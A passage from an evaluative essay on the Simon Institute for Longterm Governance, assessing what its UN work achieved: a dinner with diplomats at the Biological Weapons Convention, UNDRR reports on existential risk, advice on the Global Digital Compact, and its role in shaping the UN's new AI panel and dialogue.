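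| Policymakers better understand global catastrophic risks and longtermism | Two international organisations wanted to learn more after a workshop |
| Longtermists better understand international policymaking | Talks and discussions with researchers in Oxford and Cambridge |
| Individuals improve their career plans | About 33 advice calls |
| Research can pass academic peer review | The journal *Complexity* accepted one paper |

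Only the last of these, the paper "A Computational Turn in Policy Process Studies", was judged by outsiders. It models policy change as a set of networks that shape one another over time. Its acceptance shows that the founders could do research to an academic standard. It gives little evidence about their effect on policy, and they did not expect policymakers to use the paper directly.

The evidence on training is the weakest, because an invitation to run an exercise does not show that anyone later used what they learned. The pandemic had moved most UN events online, which left few chances to try the exercises. Of the people the institute advised on careers, one decided to stay at a French think tank and another chose a master's degree in public policy over going into politics. The institute expected most of the value of this advice to appear only after several years, and nobody knows what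 these people would have done without it.

Aaron Gertler, a reader of the launch post, found some of the criteria fuzzy and asked what would happen if the institute failed. Seifert agreed that they were fuzzy and said the team would take baseline measurements in its first pilots by the end of September 2021, then collect data for a year. That would have let the team compare what policymakers knew before and after the training.

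Neither the survey results nor any verdict from the board appears to be public. The institute kept operating after March 2023, so the board evidently did not close it, but that is only weak evidence of how it scored. The institute had also promised a more systematic assessment of its impact for the third quarter of 2022, and an evaluation of its work on the UN's Summit of the Future after the summit. These do not appear to be public either, though donors may have seen them privately.

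### A dinner worth $50,000

The institute put a dollar value on only one of its early results, the November 2021 dinner with senior diplomats. The dinner took place alongside a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons. The researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had asked for help with their visit. A biosecurity grantmaker said they would have paid about $50,000 for the dinner, which cost $6,000 to $7,000.

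On these figures, the dinner was worth seven or eight times what it cost. The $50,000 is also more than the $46,000 that EA Funds granted the institute in its first year, so if the grantmaker was right, the institute's main funders had badly undervalued it.

The $50,000 valuation deserves some weight because a grantmaker is used to comparing uses of money. But the grantmaker is anonymous, and the institute reported the figure itself. Nobody paid the $50,000, and people often name a higher price when they do not have to pay it. Multiplying the figure by the number of events would not give their total value, because a first introduction to a group of diplomats is worth much more than a tenth introduction.

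The figure also doesn't account for what would have happened without the institute. The founders thought the Oxford group would have been unlikely to meet the same people, but they called such estimates educated guesses at best. If the group had an even chance of making the same contacts alone, the institute's contribution would be worth $25,000, still about four times the cost.

One funder thought the contacts were worth $50,000, but they are not known to have changed the convention or any country's policy. The institute said the contacts had already helped other projects but did not name any. The Future of Humanity Institute has since closed (Sundaram and Mani, 2025, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*), so any lasting benefit depends on where its researchers took their contacts.

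### From a Cambridge workshop to two UN reports

In the same period, Clarissa Rios Rojas of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked the institute to help design a workshop series for more than 30 researchers and policy specialists. She wanted to build a lasting network between people who study global catastrophes and people who work on disarmament and disasters. According to the institute, she found its ideas and facilitation instrumental. The two organisations were already close, since the centre's executive director sat on the institute's board.

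The network may not have lasted. Sundaram and Mani, who both work at the Cambridge centre, write about it in the past tense. But the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies around the world, had told the institute that they wanted to understand these risks better. Both later worked with the institute.

The first UN report was part of a review of the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster risk between 2015 and 2030. UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a 61-page study of biotechnology and AI, argues that a worst-case global disaster is becoming more likely, and that both existential risk and technological hazards fall within the framework. Governments have already accepted the framework, so officials could work on these risks without negotiating a new agreement. UNDRR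 had published the study by 17 March 2023, almost exactly when the founders' 24 months ran out.

A Digital Watch profile credits the institute with delivering this study and calls it the first UN report on its subject. The profile reads like the institute's own account, and UNDRR lists only itself as the source. The institute's role is still plausible, because UN offices often publish outside experts' work under their own name.

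Governments finished reviewing the framework at a meeting in New York that May. They adopted a political declaration that renewed their commitment to align disaster work with other international agendas, particularly on climate and biodiversity, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–19 May 2023* (2023). The institute spoke at the meeting, but its study has no known link to the declaration's wording.

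The institute clearly contributed to the second report, *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, since Stauffer is its first author and Seifert is a co-author. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) wrote it with staff from UNDRR, the science council, the Cambridge centre and University College London. According to a UNDRR event record, the report identifies ten geological, biological, technological and social hazards that can spread from one system to another and overwhelm the usual emergency response. Climate change and AI could make them much worse.

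UNDRR also held an online session, the *Global Risk Dialogue*, on what the report's findings meant for risk research. Sundaram and Mani cite the report as a sign that the UN takes extreme risks more seriously, but both helped write it. It would be stronger evidence if a government had added one of the ten hazards to its national risk assessment because of the report, but no such case is known.

Even UNDRR's interest in existential risk may have had several causes. One commenter in the effective altruism community gave most of the credit to James Throup, who worked for another organisation.

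### Our Common Agenda and the Global Digital Compact

The institute's largest bet in 2022 was on the UN Secretary-General's report *Our Common Agenda*. The institute considered 17 of the report's 69 proposals directly relevant to longtermist goals. It credited the philosopher Toby Ord and staff from the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, with helping to introduce the idea of existential risk through their contacts in the Secretary-General's office. It did not claim to have got the proposals into the report itself.

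The institute wanted to influence how the agenda developed. It reported that the Secretary-General's office had asked it to help, and over about six months it held three workshops with diplomats, UN officials, academics, companies and civil society. Governments were due to settle many of the proposals at the Summit of the Future, which the UN planned for September 2023 but held a year later. There they adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covers AI.

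The workshops led the institute to send in its own advice on the compact. *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, the Simon Institute's submission from 2023, contains four recommendations:

- a UN training programme on AI, with scholarships for experts from poorer countries
- an international forum to coordinate the auditing of AI systems, similar to one that nuclear regulators have
- public sharing of incidents in which AI causes harm
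- safety standards that work across different national rules

Before writing its own submission, the institute read those that others had made by the end of January 2023 and tried to cover what they had left out. This makes its influence a little easier to trace than usual, because if an idea that few others had proposed later appeared in a UN agreement, the institute would have a good claim to some of the credit.

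The auditing forum is probably the most distinctive of the four ideas, but it does not seem to exist yet. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) still found no global mechanism for assessing cross-border AI risks and proposed a common framework for testing advanced models. Training and shared standards have received more attention at the UN, but many governments and companies also wanted them.

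In 2024 the institute wrote a seven-page response to the first draft of the compact. It liked the draft's concrete proposals for new bodies, according to a summary by a reader, SebastianSchmidt (2024), in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. It wanted the text to treat advanced AI separately from narrow systems and to set red lines, or levels of risk that no one may exceed. It also asked for credit to developing countries for their part in producing AI, and for a decision on where governments would make rules together.

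A match between these requests and later drafts of the compact would be weak evidence of the institute's influence, because the UN received hundreds of contributions, including some from China and Microsoft. A change in the next draft that only the institute had requested would be more convincing.

### The UN's new AI bodies

The compact led to two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss the technology. Camelli and de Mooij trace both to the final report of a UN advisory body on AI in 2024. Governments endorsed both ideas in the compact, and the General Assembly set up the bodies in August 2025. Neither was among the institute's four recommendations of 2023, so its best claim is to have influenced how they work, not the decision to create them.

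The institute made the design of the Panel its priority until September 2025. Besides its workshops for negotiators, it published a report on how to structure the two bodies. According to an invitation to *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, a San Francisco event that 39 people attended, the institute hoped for a Panel that would quickly build agreement on new AI capabilities and risks, support discussion based on evidence, and have the backing of both the United States and China.

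The results so far match the first two aims better than the third. The Panel has 40 members from every region and released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than a year after the General Assembly created it. The United Nations (2026) announced that governments would hear the Panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. A full report will follow in 2027. But Brookings, a US think tank, reviewed that summer's meetings in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* and saw the United States and China moving further apart.

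The institute's invitation also shows how difficult its position is, because it presents the institute as a neutral facilitator yet discusses how the West can "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check". The founders had warned in 2022 that speaking differently to different audiences might cause confusion. Such confusion would harm the institute more than most organisations, because it wants both Washington and Beijing to trust it.

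*Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* (Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier, 2026) reports that more than 2,000 people and organisations took part in the first Dialogue. *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (Chatham House, 2026) describes one idea that came out of it, a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing efforts without creating a global regulator. The Dialogue does not negotiate treaties, and even an organisation that deserved full credit for it would so far have achieved only a new place to talk. That could be valuable, since many countries have no part in other international work on AI, but it is still several steps away from making AI safer.

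The General Assembly gave the Dialogue no new money from the regular UN budget. A process with few staff probably needs more outside help, so a small organisation like the institute may have more influence than expected for its size.

### Training and recent publications

The institute says it has trained many diplomats, but no attendance figures are available. Digital Watch lists the institute's courses and briefings without participant numbers. Without these figures, it is impossible to calculate the cost per person or tell whether the institute reached a hundred diplomats or a thousand. Attendance alone would not show what the training achieved. The before-and-after surveys the founders planned in 2021 would be a better measure, and they would be cheap to run at a course the institute already teaches.

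The institute's recent publications include a memo on diplomacy between the United States and China. Stauffer also seems to have contributed to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), a paper on the international AI summits that governments have held since 2023. The paper includes his biography alongside those of Western researchers and Chinese experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. This supports the institute's claim that it works with experts from both sides, but it does not show that governments have followed the paper's advice.

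### Why the institute's share is hard to measure

Any of the UN's 193 member states can propose or resist a change to a text. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue and had to find wording that most governments could accept. A sentence in the final resolution may combine suggestions from several countries, each with its own advisers.

Several other groups also offered advice. On 4 April 2025, two days after a public consultation, a group of organisations and individuals sent the two ambassadors their comments on the draft in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025). A month later, Morse, Trager and Lall's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) offered a design based on lessons from fields such as nuclear weapons and civil aviation. If governments adopt something that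 several groups recommended, each group can honestly say that it got what it asked for.

Some of the institute's most useful work may leave no record, because it gives private support to individual policymakers, and a diplomat has little reason to tell other governments that an idea came from a think tank. The lack of public evidence is therefore a weaker sign of failure than it would be for an organisation that campaigns openly. Without that evidence, donors have to rely on the institute's word or ask the diplomats themselves.

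Nuño Sempere, the commenter who doubted that the 2022 update would win over funders, raised this problem at the time. He thought *Our Common Agenda* was the strongest part of the institute's case but could not see how funding the institute would lead to results at the UN. He wanted an estimate of how much $4 million would improve the agenda, and how much funding the agenda would then influence. He also asked what the institute's "mandate" from UN bodies involved.

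Sempere sketched a model himself, in which the institute influences the agenda, the agenda influences the UN's development goals, and the goals influence foreign aid. He guessed that it was wrong and asked the founders for a better one. A year earlier, he had tried to find out how governments chose the existing development goals and how much these affected American aid, but answered neither question.

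His request was reasonable, but a model would not have settled the matter. If a well-designed Panel is worth $1 billion more to the world than a poor one, the three large grants of 2024 and 2025, about $2.2 million in total, would pay for themselves by making the better design just 0.22 percentage points more likely. Nobody could observe such a small change. A supporter could assume one percentage point and get $10 million of value, while a sceptic could assume a hundredth of a point and get $100,000. A model would still have helped donors see which assumptions they had to believe.

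Seifert thanked Sempere for "very reasonable critiques" but did not supply the estimate. He wrote that he had meant to answer in depth, but that doing so was never the best use of his time. He pointed to the institute's blog, admitted that it was written for a UN audience, and accepted that Sempere might remain undecided. His choice was understandable for a small team, but it left the main question unanswered.

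Sempere later softened his tone and said he would now give such feedback in private. But he did not think he had been "exactly wrong", and he did not withdraw his request for a model. The institute is not known to have published one since.
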